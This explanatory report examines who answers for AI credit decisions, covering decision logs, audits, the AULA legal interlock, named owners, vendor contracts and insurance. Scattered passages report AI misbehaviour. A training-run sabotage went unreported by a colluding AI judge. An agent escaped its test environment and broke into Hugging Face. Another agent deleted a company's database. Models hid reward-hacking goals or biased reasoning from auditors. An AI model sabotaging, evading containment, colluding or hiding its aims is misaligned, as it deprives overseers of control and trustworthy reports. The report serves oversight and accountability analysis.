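The evidence closest to lending comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked models to assess job candidates. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer a candidate's background from clues such as their college, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Even an officer who read that reasoning for every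 application would not have found the bias.

Written reasoning is not always misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would justify contradictory answers to a question and its reverse, such as whether place A is north of place B and whether B is north of A. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are now old, and newer ones can do more without writing their reasoning down.

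The lender can therefore use the model's stated reasons as clues to test, but copying them untested into the refusal letter could fall short of the CJEU's standard, which requires an account of what the controller actually did.

### What an auditor can find out

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues compare what auditors can learn with different kinds of access. An auditor who can only send queries might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for time in the job. If 90 pairs get different decisions, time in the job affected the decision in 9 per cent of the pairs. The method needs no help from the model provider, but it detects only the effects of fields the auditor thinks to vary. Some faults may appear only when two or more fields change together, and an application with 30 fields has 435 possible pairs.

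Documents show what the companies knew and did. The supplier's change log might show when the supplier introduced Rule 14, and its test results might show that nobody had checked the rule on people who had recently changed jobs. An auditor with internal access to the model can examine its activity, retrain it or alter it to see what happens. Karvonen and Marks used such access to find and suppress the internal signals for race and gender. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 per cent.

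An experiment at Anthropic suggests that an audit's success can depend on how much access the auditors have. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The experiment used one specially prepared model, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it is unclear which made the difference.

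Outside auditors rarely get that much access to a commercial model. The AI Act generally lets providers of credit systems assess their own compliance, without an outside audit.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the audits and the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

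Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

These audits are also narrow, mainly comparing how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selected 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.75, which is a warning but does not explain why the rates differ. A similar audit of the lender could miss the people who had recently changed jobs, because they are not one of the groups it compares.

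The supplier might offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 instead. This international standard, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including how to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. An outside body checks that the organisation has such a management system and follows it. One of the standard's 38 reference controls concerns event logs, but an organisation can omit a control if it justifies doing so.

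The certificate does not show that any model is accurate or fair, or that the supplier handled a particular application correctly. It may not even cover the credit product, so the lender should read its stated scope. The lender still has to question the supplier, though a certified supplier is more likely to have someone who can answer.

### Attaching the law to an agent's actions

AI agents need a different kind of record because they may take actions that nobody planned. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that would check each legally significant action before it happens. They report that some banks block customers' AI agents, and quote a former Morgan Stanley executive who explains that banks have no agreed way to verify what a customer has authorised.

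Under AULA, an independent registry would link every agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal document setting out what it may do. Software outside the agent, called a legal interlock, would check each proposed action against that document, then allow it, deny it, or refer it to a person or another part of the system for a decision.

Suppose the lender's document-chasing agent tries to change an applicant's employment history. Its mandate covers only reading payslips and sending reminders, so the interlock blocks the change. The interlock records the agent's identity, the clause and version it applied, the verdict, the time and a digest of the data involved. If the parties have agreed, the system also keeps an encrypted copy of the data. The record remains even if the agent existed for only 30 seconds.

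A "legal context clause" would connect the mandate to the law by identifying the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to the type of action and the place. The system would look up the version in force that day. If someone has translated a rule into code, the interlock could apply it directly. Otherwise a designated evaluator would interpret the ordinary text, or a person would decide. The record would name each provision and its version, so a court could later see which law the system had applied, but not necessarily whether the law had been interpreted correctly.

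Much of this depends on things that do not exist yet. Some governments publish legislation in a form that software can retrieve, but most projects to turn rules into code are still pilots and focus on precise rules, such as tax calculations. A duty to take "reasonable care" is hard to turn into code. The protocol that would let an agent prove its authority to another organisation also lacks a detailed technical specification.

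Blycha and colleagues cite tests of a simpler software layer that checked AI models' answers for government advisory services. The layer improved the answers of all four models across about 12,600 scored responses in two Australian states. But the researchers who tested it limited their recommendations to single questions and answers, and excluded agents.

Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but the results are not out. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about preventing failures rest on AULA's design, and that they still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks, such as an interlock forging or suppressing its own records. They have not yet reported how much delay the checks would cause. Badly drafted mandates could do more harm than good, and an agent running outside the system would escape its controls. AULA would have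 stopped PocketOS's agent only if the agent's request to delete the database had been required to pass through an interlock.

Even if AULA works as its designers intend, it would record what an agent tried to do and under whose authority, but not why the agent tried to do it. When a lender's system refuses a loan, AULA would add little to a good log entry, since nobody doubts that the system was working for the lender.

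### What each remedy fixes, and who can use it

The table rates the remedies against the causes of low visibility at the lender. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Cost | Use to a claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log entries | Facts that nobody recorded, and facts the supplier holds if it shares them | Low for storage, moderate for engineering and negotiation | High, if the claimant can get them |
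| Legal right to an explanation | Secrecy, at least before a court or regulator | Low to request, high if the dispute goes to court | High, but only as good as the records behind it |
| Counterfactual tests | Not knowing which inputs mattered, though not how the model used them | Low to moderate | High for an individual refusal |
| Audit by queries | Patterns that staff have not noticed | Moderate | High if the results are public |
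| Audit with documents and internal access | Information other companies hold, and a little of what happens inside the model | High, and it needs their cooperation | Low if the report stays confidential |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Poor organisation at the certified company | Moderate to high for that company | Low |
| AULA | Unrecorded actions by agents and doubts about their authority | Unknown | Potentially high, but untested |

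The lender should start with the log and the counterfactual tests, which together would have exposed Rule 14 at a modest cost. An audit that queries the system is worth adding because it can find patterns before anyone complains. Access to a hosted model's internals is the hardest to obtain and still would not fully explain a single refusal.

Fuller records would also give claimants more evidence. The applicant could show that a single rule was the reason they were refused the loan. With thousands of entries, an expert could work out whether that rule disproportionately affects women returning to work or younger people. If it does, one complaint could become a claim on behalf of many people. A lender worried about this might record as little as the law allows and delete the records after six months.

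That would be risky, because courts can hold missing or withheld records against a defendant. Records can also protect a careful lender, which could use them to prove that it had tested its system, found Rule 14 and asked the supplier to remove it.

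## Does naming a responsible manager help?

A log that exposes Rule 14 is useful only if someone at the lender reads it and can get the rule changed, so management advice often recommends naming a person to answer for the system. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 29 experts responded, of whom 16 agreed, five strongly agreed, three were neutral and five disagreed or strongly disagreed.

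Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talking as if agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to "launder responsibility". Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought doing so might be fine in other contexts.

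The vote shows that most of these experts do not want companies to treat software as the decision maker. The statement they voted on did not mention naming a responsible person, so the result is not evidence that doing so works.

The article about the panel recommends that companies "Name a human accountable for every decision" and also "Govern the system, not the agent", with responsibility shared among the developers, the deployer and the people who decided how to use the system. SmarterArticles finds these recommendations in tension, because naming one person is much easier than holding everyone involved to account. At the lender, the name on a refusal would be the loan officer's, although the supplier wrote Rule 14 and a manager accepted the product.

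### Who answers for AI in companies now

Companies disagree on whom to blame. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, Gaetano (2026) reports that studies have found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

Many companies may be unable to identify the right person even after an incident. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why*, 28 per cent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human "sponsor". The link is easily lost if, for example, several agents share one login. A figure like this depends heavily on which organisations took part and what they meant by "reliably".

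A 2026 report by the Deloitte AI Institute found that nearly 74 per cent of companies plan to deploy AI agents within two years, but only 21 per cent say they have a mature model for governing them. Developments Today's *AI agents are becoming a governance problem, not just a productivity tool* took these figures from sponsored content produced with a Deloitte practice. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and companies may define "mature" differently.

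The number of decisions that need an owner is likely to grow. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports on a BCG-sponsored survey, which iAfrica says covered 2,102 executives in 21 industries and 116 countries. BCG's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* reports that 10 per cent of organisations had given AI decision-making powers, and that respondents expected this to reach 35 per cent in three years.

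These surveys suggest that responsibility for AI is often unclear, but they do not test whether companies with a named owner do less harm.

### What an owner needs

*Responsibility Before Automation* argues that meaningful oversight depends on what a person can see and change, and on "what happens when they say no", not just on whether a process stops at their screen. It also cites the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which calls for the people in charge to be "empowered, responsible, and trained".

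If the lender makes its head of lending the owner of the credit system, she first needs an inventory of the AI that affects loans. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders* recommends a central register of every agent, including those still in development or on trial. Each entry would record the agent's owner, permissions, autonomy, stage of development and permitted models. The lender's register should also include the credit system and any chatbots its loan officers use.

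The register has to show what an agent can do with all its permissions together. INFORMS (2026) describes "autonomy creep", in which companies add permissions one at a time without reviewing the total. Suppose the lender's document-chasing agent gets permission to read payslips in January, to send emails in March and to update contact details in June. Each change looks harmless on its own, but together they allow the agent to enter a wrong email address and send someone's financial details to a stranger. BCG similarly warns that upgrades to a successful agent may not trigger a full review. The head of lending should therefore have to approve every new permission after seeing the ones the agent already has.

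She also needs more than a monthly refusal rate to see how the system treats applicants. She should receive the decision logs, complaints grouped by cause, and notice of any change the supplier makes. Making her the owner will not get her this information if the contract does not entitle the lender to it.

If the responsible manager checks 100 refusals a week at six minutes each, that takes ten hours, so she will probably need an analyst. She also needs a budget for outside tests that she can spend without asking the people whose sales targets depend on the system.

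Finally, she must be able to limit or stop the system, which is easier if the lender has a replacement. In the earlier example, the opaque system earned £400,000 a year before compensation, £60,000 more than a readable scorecard. Stopping the system costs about £1,150 a week if the scorecard is ready to use, but about £7,700 a week if the lender has no replacement and has to stop lending. Without a replacement, her colleagues will press her much harder to leave the system running.

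### An owner for each decision or each system

If the lender names a loan officer as the owner of each decision, the applicant has someone to speak to and the officer can respond to unusual circumstances. But an officer with 600 decisions a day has only 36 seconds for each.

More time would not solve every problem. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a credit officer who approves the final decision after the system has determined what deserves attention. The officer has authority over the choice but less control over how it arose. Anandarajan, a professor at Drexel University, adds that a late review can correct an outcome but rarely clarifies who is accountable for it.

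Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić studied banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. According to SmarterArticles, they found that companies expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. Having to justify the AI's decisions tended to make workers agree with it if they learned nothing new from the people they spoke to.

Some experts do correct AI well. Radiologists using an AI tool on more than 32,000 scans overrode it about 2 per cent of the time, or on roughly 640 scans, and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). The figures do not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists accepted. Radiologists can also examine the scan themselves, while a loan officer may have little information beyond the score.

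A manager responsible for the whole system looks for patterns across it. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* recommends that each area of a business have at least one human role for overseeing its agents and judging when they are ready for more autonomy.

Suppose the lender issues 1,500 refusals in a five-day week, half of all its decisions, and Rule 14 wrongly causes 45 of them (3 per cent). Checking every refusal properly would take 150 hours. A random sample of 100 would take ten hours and have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 45 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). One case might look like an accident, but the sample would contain three on average. The owner could then search the logs for every refusal that Rule 14 decided, reopen those cases and have the supplier remove the rule.

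The lender could also hold back each week's refusal letters until the owner has checked the sample. This would catch more errors before they reach applicants, but everyone refused would wait longer for an answer. In either case, a mistake that affects only one applicant has about a one in 15 chance of being in the sample, so applicants still need a way to ask for an individual review.

### Limits that apply before the system acts

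A named owner can do little about an action that is over in seconds. Crane, the founder and chief executive of PocketOS, was clearly in charge when an agent deleted the company's database. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that he was still working to restore service 30 hours later. A token that could change only web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

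Managers cannot rely on the methods they use with employees. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that the fear of losing their job can restrain employees from misusing authority, whereas an AI system has no career to protect, so the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Liability matters mainly after the damage, unless it leads the organisation to adopt controls that work before the system acts.

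DeBardeleben recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires and testing changes in a disposable copy. Sensitive actions should require separate approval, and the system should refuse to act when its authorisation is unclear. Staff should be able to undo its actions and stop it from outside. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it.

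A second AI model added as a reviewer is not necessarily independent of the model it reviews. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record but did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

The lender could use narrow permissions to keep the document-chasing agent from editing records, as a mandate under AULA would. It could also stop the credit system from cancelling more than 20 credit lines a day without the head of lending's approval. If a change in the hosted model made 2,000 borrowers look too risky overnight, 1,980 would keep their credit until she had investigated.

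Communications of the ACM's *We need AI systems that can govern themselves* makes the stronger claim that developers can build policies into a system so that it is "incapable of violating them". It also calls for kill switches and clear routes to human review. An incident in July 2026 shows why those are needed. DeBardeleben reports that during an OpenAI security evaluation, an agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

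Approving each action would have taken a person 293 hours at one minute each, so an owner for every decision was not a realistic alternative. But the limits on the system failed too. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse such tasks and relied on containment that did not hold, and somebody still has to answer for choices like these.

The table compares the three designs at the lender. Its entries are judgements and assume that each owner has the evidence and powers described above.

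| Problem | Owner for each decision | Owner for each system | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant has unusual circumstances | Can catch it, given enough time | Will probably miss it without a complaint | Help only if they send such cases to a person |
| Rule 14 causes wrong refusals | May reverse some but miss the pattern | Likely to find the pattern | Do not help, because the system is allowed to refuse loans |
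| An agent tries to edit an applicant's employment history | Can stop it only if every edit waits for approval | Finds it afterwards in the logs | Block it, if they cover every route to the records |
| The system suddenly cancels 2,000 credit lines | Can stop it, if staff really check each one | Finds it after the first reports | Stop all but 20 |

The head of lending should therefore be responsible for the whole system and approve its limits, while loan officers answer only for the cases they have time to examine.

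### Turning gaps into requirements

Mao and colleagues offer a method for working out what each person needs before a company builds or installs a system. It has four steps:

1. Describe the system as a pattern, P = C × T × S. C is how often people can intervene, T is how transparent the system is, and S covers other relevant features, such as the sensitivity of the decision. The multiplication sign means that the analyst considers these features in combination.
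2. Describe each person's role, R = A × I × H, where A is their authority, I is how they interact with the system, and H covers other human factors, such as workload.
3. Compare the pattern with each role to find responsibility gaps, G = P × R.
4. Turn each gap into requirements for the system or for people.

The lender's credit system offers little control or transparency, and its decisions are sensitive. The loan officer approves results, and the head of lending monitors the process. For a system like this, the method's reference table lists the risk that the officer will formally approve results they have no authority to change. For the head of lending, it lists the risk that several people will share responsibility without any of them clearly accepting it.

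The lender could then require the system to show the officer which rules lowered the score, and could give the officer authority to reverse the refusal. It could also require the head of lending to audit the logs every month. But the lender cannot meet the first requirement if the supplier refuses to reveal the system's rules.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each participant analysed one medical documentation system with an ordinary method for deriving requirements from goals, and another with the same method plus the new steps. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 4.33 to the statement that the new approach was more effective overall. The new approach took them 30.58 minutes, compared with 29.13 for the ordinary method.

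Two independent experts then rated the requirements without knowing which approach had produced them. The average consistency rating rose from 3.67 to 4.46, but completeness barely changed, from 3.63 to 3.67. The rating for how clearly participants documented their reasoning from step to step fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.71. Overall quality rose from 3.71 to 3.88. The method may therefore help people write more coherent requirements without helping them find many more problems.

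All participants appear to have used the ordinary method first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. On the questionnaire, they also had to agree or disagree that the new approach was better, and this wording can encourage agreement. The experiment ended with written requirements, and nobody built a system from them.

### Would harm fall, or correction come sooner?

The experiment therefore cannot show whether the requirements would protect anyone. DeBardeleben argues for limits on engineering grounds but does not measure their results, and the BCG panel gave opinions. None of this work shows that naming an owner or setting limits reduces harm or speeds up correction.

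The lender could test its own arrangements. DeBardeleben suggests presenting a deployment with a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it, and checking that staff can still undo a wrong change under pressure. The lender could put a faulty rule into a copy of the credit system, add the results to the owner's usual reports, and time how long she takes to notice the fault and then to switch the rule off. If she finds the fault in a week but needs two months to get the supplier to act, a better contract would help the lender more than replacing her.

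### When the owner becomes a scapegoat

SmarterArticles objects that naming one owner may simply move the blame from the company to the nearest employee, who did not design the system and had little power to stop it. A named owner can become what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

*The decision no one authored* gives the objection a philosophical basis. In its example, a company that uses AI in recruitment can easily name the recruiter responsible for a decision, but no one has done the work of evaluating the candidate, so holding the recruiter responsible is just "finding someone to blame". Ricardo Alvarez of the retailer Coppel raises a similar worry in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, where he says that asking AI by default is a way for staff to renounce their responsibility.

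MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues that the search for a single culprit is losing relevance because decisions now emerge from networks of people and machines. That is a good reason for investigators to look beyond the first person they identify, but a weaker reason to name no responsible manager, since someone still has to read the complaints and switch the system off when necessary.

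Whether the owner is a scapegoat depends on what she could have done before the failure. Suppose the head of lending asks in March for the supplier's rules and money to test them, and the board refuses both. If Rule 14 is discovered in October, it would be unfair to blame her. The lender should record such requests so that the people who refused them are held responsible. She should also be able to decline the post if it lacks the necessary powers, and to report problems directly to the board.

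Now suppose she had the logs, an analyst and the authority to switch to the scorecard. In June the analyst showed her that Rule 14 was rejecting sound applicants, and she left the rule running until October to meet a lending target. She would deserve blame for the refusals after June, even though she never understood how the model worked. For the earlier refusals, the lender would have to ask whether anyone, including the supplier that wrote the rule, could reasonably have found the problem sooner.

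## Can contracts and insurance move the loss to those who can see the fault?

With the right contract, the head of lending could require the supplier to remove Rule 14. A contract can also let the lender recover from the supplier any compensation it pays a borrower. A model addendum for companies buying AI, from Business Law Today (2024), justifies such protection on the grounds that the customer usually controls only how it uses the system and what data it enters.

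Four kinds of clause decide who pays for a loss. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that a new version will change no more than 1 per cent of decisions on a fixed set of past applications. If the supplier breaks it, the lender has a claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, such as compensation the lender owes to borrowers. A liability cap limits how much one company must pay the other, and an exclusion removes liability for some kinds of loss.

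Other clauses give the lender information. An audit right lets it inspect the supplier's rules, records and tests. A notice clause requires the supplier to announce model changes in advance, and a cooperation clause requires it to preserve evidence and help investigate complaints.

### What two model providers promise

The supplier can pass on only what it gets from the model provider. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. Both are standard terms, and large customers may negotiate better ones. OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but the January 2026 version still limits liability to 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026).

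| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects, but outputs may be inaccurate |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months, except under indemnities | Payments for the previous 12 months, except under indemnities or for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
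| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions |
| Audit | No right in the main terms | A copy of an independent security audit, at most once a year |
| Notice of model changes | No duty in the main terms | Only if an update materially reduces what the service can do; the customer may then leave |

Neither indemnity covers a borrower whose credit line the system wrongly cancelled. OpenAI's warranty would help only if its documentation had promised something about the task. Its notice clause is similarly limited, since an update could improve the model overall and still make it harsher on people who had recently changed jobs. The supplier can monitor the provider's published change log but must work out for itself how the changes affect credit ratings.

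Both agreements incorporate a separate addendum on personal data. The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits of that processing, but these audits need not examine the quality of the model's ratings. Anthropic's main terms require customers to answer its reasonable requests for information about compliance with its usage policy, but do not require Anthropic to help investigate a disputed output.

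Some contract terms even shift risk towards the companies that can see less. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's own applications, and the liability cap does not apply. If a borrower sued OpenAI over the lender's credit system, the system's supplier might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's equivalent is narrower, covering claims related to the data a customer submits or to prohibited uses.

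OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for supervising its agentic features and for what those features do. Customers also lose OpenAI's indemnity for outputs that they modify or combine with other companies' products. The supplier loses it whenever it turns a rating into a score, although a credit rating is unlikely to lead to a copyright claim.

### How common are such terms?

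The best-known figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses its data, and State of AI gives the results, dated March 2025. By this count, 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of ordinary online software vendors. Only 17 per cent of AI vendors promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 per cent of ordinary vendors. A third of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

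These figures are weak evidence of what a credit supplier would offer. The comparison gives percentages but not the number of contracts, and other accounts describe the 88 per cent as vendors that cap liability at a single month's fees, a much harsher term. If State of AI's version is right, caps are normal across the software industry, and AI vendors differ from other vendors more in how little they promise about the product.

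Fewer benchmarks exist for clauses on model transparency or accountability. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI clauses out of its favourability scores because market practice has not settled. A lender that asks for an audit right therefore cannot easily show that its request is normal.

### What a low cap does to the supplier's incentives

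In the earlier example, a fault in the credit system has a 2 per cent chance each year of costing borrowers £5 million, and the supplier could prevent it with £30,000 of tests a year. Suppose the lender is liable for the whole loss and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £200,000, a year's fees. The supplier then expects to pay at most £4,000 a year (2 per cent of £200,000), so it has no financial reason to spend £30,000 on the tests. If the fault occurs, the lender bears the other £4.8 million.

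If the fault was in the hosted model, the supplier may try to recover its £200,000 from the model provider. But if it pays the provider £40,000 a year and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, it can recover at most £40,000, and only if it proves that the provider broke a promise. If it recovers the full £40,000, the model provider bears 0.8 per cent of the loss, the supplier 3.2 per cent and the lender 96 per cent.

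The supplier's cap would have to exceed £1.5 million before the tests were worth their cost, because 2 per cent of £1.5 million is £30,000. With a £2 million cap, the supplier would expect to pay £40,000 a year without tests, so it would run them. Running them would cost it £26,000 a year more than it expects to pay under the low cap. The lender would save £96,000 a year in expected losses, so it could offer a higher fee that left both companies better off. A higher cap is of little use if the supplier would go bankrupt before paying it, so the lender should also require the supplier to carry insurance.

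An audit right can help even if the cap stays at £200,000. The lender could pay the supplier £35,000 a year to run the tests and spend another £10,000 checking that it did, a total of £45,000 to avoid an expected loss of £96,000. Without the right to check, the lender might pay for tests that never take place. The audit right alone would change little, because an auditor might find that nobody had tested anything.

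The low cap matters less if the supplier has many customers. If one fault would affect eight similar lenders, and the same tests would protect them all, the supplier's expected payments rise to £32,000 a year and the tests become worthwhile. This assumes that every lender notices the fault, proves its claim and recovers up to the cap. A supplier may also test its product to protect its reputation, even if its contracts don't require it.

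### Why small lenders seldom get better terms

A lender that pays £200,000 a year and asks for a £2 million liability cap is asking the supplier to risk ten years' fees. The supplier may prefer to lose the customer, especially if the same fault could trigger claims from all its other customers. It may also refuse audits by individual lenders, because dozens of them would each want its engineers' time and access to its rules. And it cannot give lenders more access to the hosted model than it has itself.

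Negotiation is expensive too. State of AI gives 60 to 90 days as a realistic time for legal review at a mid-sized customer with no existing agreement with the vendor. A large bank can spread the legal cost over a bigger contract and credibly threaten to leave. Small lenders could jointly commission one confidential audit of the supplier, which would cost each of them less and interrupt the supplier only once.

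Legislation can also make up for weak bargaining power. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, though many non-bank lenders fall outside the Act. Once Article 25 of the AI Act applies to credit systems, the supplier and the companies whose components it uses will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier needs to comply. That could give the lender's supplier a stronger claim on the model provider, but the companies will still have to settle the details themselves.

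### Which insurance policies might pay?

Insurance may cover some of the £4.8 million that the lender cannot recover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that traditional policies rarely mentioned AI, so insurers often covered AI losses they had not priced. The industry calls this "silent AI". *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) warns that policyholders may discover gaps in their cover only when they claim. The table shows how the main types of policy could apply to the lender, though wordings differ.

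| Policy | What it usually covers | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | Seldom, because borrowers' losses are financial |
| Professional indemnity, or errors and omissions | Claims over careless services | When the system wrongly cancels credit lines; the supplier's technology policy may cover faulty software |
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computer systems | When an agent sends customer records to a stranger |
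| Directors' and officers' | Claims against the company's leaders, including legal costs | When shareholders allege that the board ignored warnings about the system |

The most widely discussed exclusions apply to general liability insurance. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms for US insurers and introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

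CG 35 08, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition covers any trained model that can generate text, images, code or other responses. The lender's hosted language model would fit even if it only ever returned a number. But the exclusion would change little for the lender, since this kind of insurance was already unlikely to pay for a borrower's financial loss.

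An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is a greater threat because it applies to directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It rules out claims connected in almost any way with developing, deploying or using AI, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Underwriting Brake* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion extends to a company's AI policies and procedures and to breaches of legal duties over its use of AI. A lender whose policies contain this exclusion might have no cover for the wrongly cancelled credit lines, and its directors might have none for a lawsuit alleging that they failed to oversee the system.

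Other insurers of directors are still waiting, but Shaping Tomorrow reports that the broker Gallagher expects exclusions to follow because "policies can't remain silent forever". Even without exclusions, insurance would not cover everything. The FCA's rules bar firms from insuring anyone against its fines, so a policy might pay a senior manager's legal costs but not the penalty.

It is unclear how many policies now contain AI exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how often the insurer uses it. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal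 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined insurers' filings with US state regulators for a September 2026 report. They found that most of the market had not stated a position on AI losses (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). They used the filings to identify insurers that excluded AI cover and inferred that the rest were silent, so they may have missed some private wordings. Some UK insurers have begun to state expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The lender should ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers the credit system.

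### How an insurer prices a risk it cannot observe

An insurer normally prices a policy by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be, then adding its costs and a return on the capital it holds for bad years. For AI, it has little past experience on which to base those estimates. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, on the "very limited claim activity to date".

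Without reliable data, the insurer may not be able to tell a careful lender from a careless one. Suppose half of lenders use a tested system with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a £5 million loss, and half use an untested one with a 3.5 per cent chance. Their expected losses are £25,000 and £175,000 a year. If the insurer charges everyone the average of £100,000, careful lenders may decide not to buy. This adverse selection would leave the insurer with the careless lenders, and it would have to charge them £175,000.

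Shared models make the problem worse, because many lenders can suffer the same fault at once. Consider an insurer that covers 100 lenders, each with a 2 per cent chance of a £5 million loss. Its average payout is £10 million a year whether or not the losses are connected, but its bad years are very different:

- If the lenders' systems fail independently, the chance of more than six losses in a year is below 1 per cent. The insurer could prepare for most bad years with £30 million.
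- If all the lenders depend on one hosted model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 98 years out of 100 on average, and £500 million in each of the other two.

If investors want an 8 per cent return on the money the insurer holds beyond its average payout, each lender would pay about £116,000 a year in the first case and £492,000 in the second, before administrative costs. The second premium is more than the £400,000 a year the credit system earns. An insurer could lower that premium by capping its total payout for any one model, but some lenders would then go without full compensation in the year they most needed it.

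Insurers have started to sell policies for AI failures despite these difficulties. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, Munich Re's aiSure provides performance warranties for AI developers and companies that use their own systems. Armilla's cover requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, focuses on legal claims against larger companies that use generative AI. Other insurers, including CFC, add AI wording to existing policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

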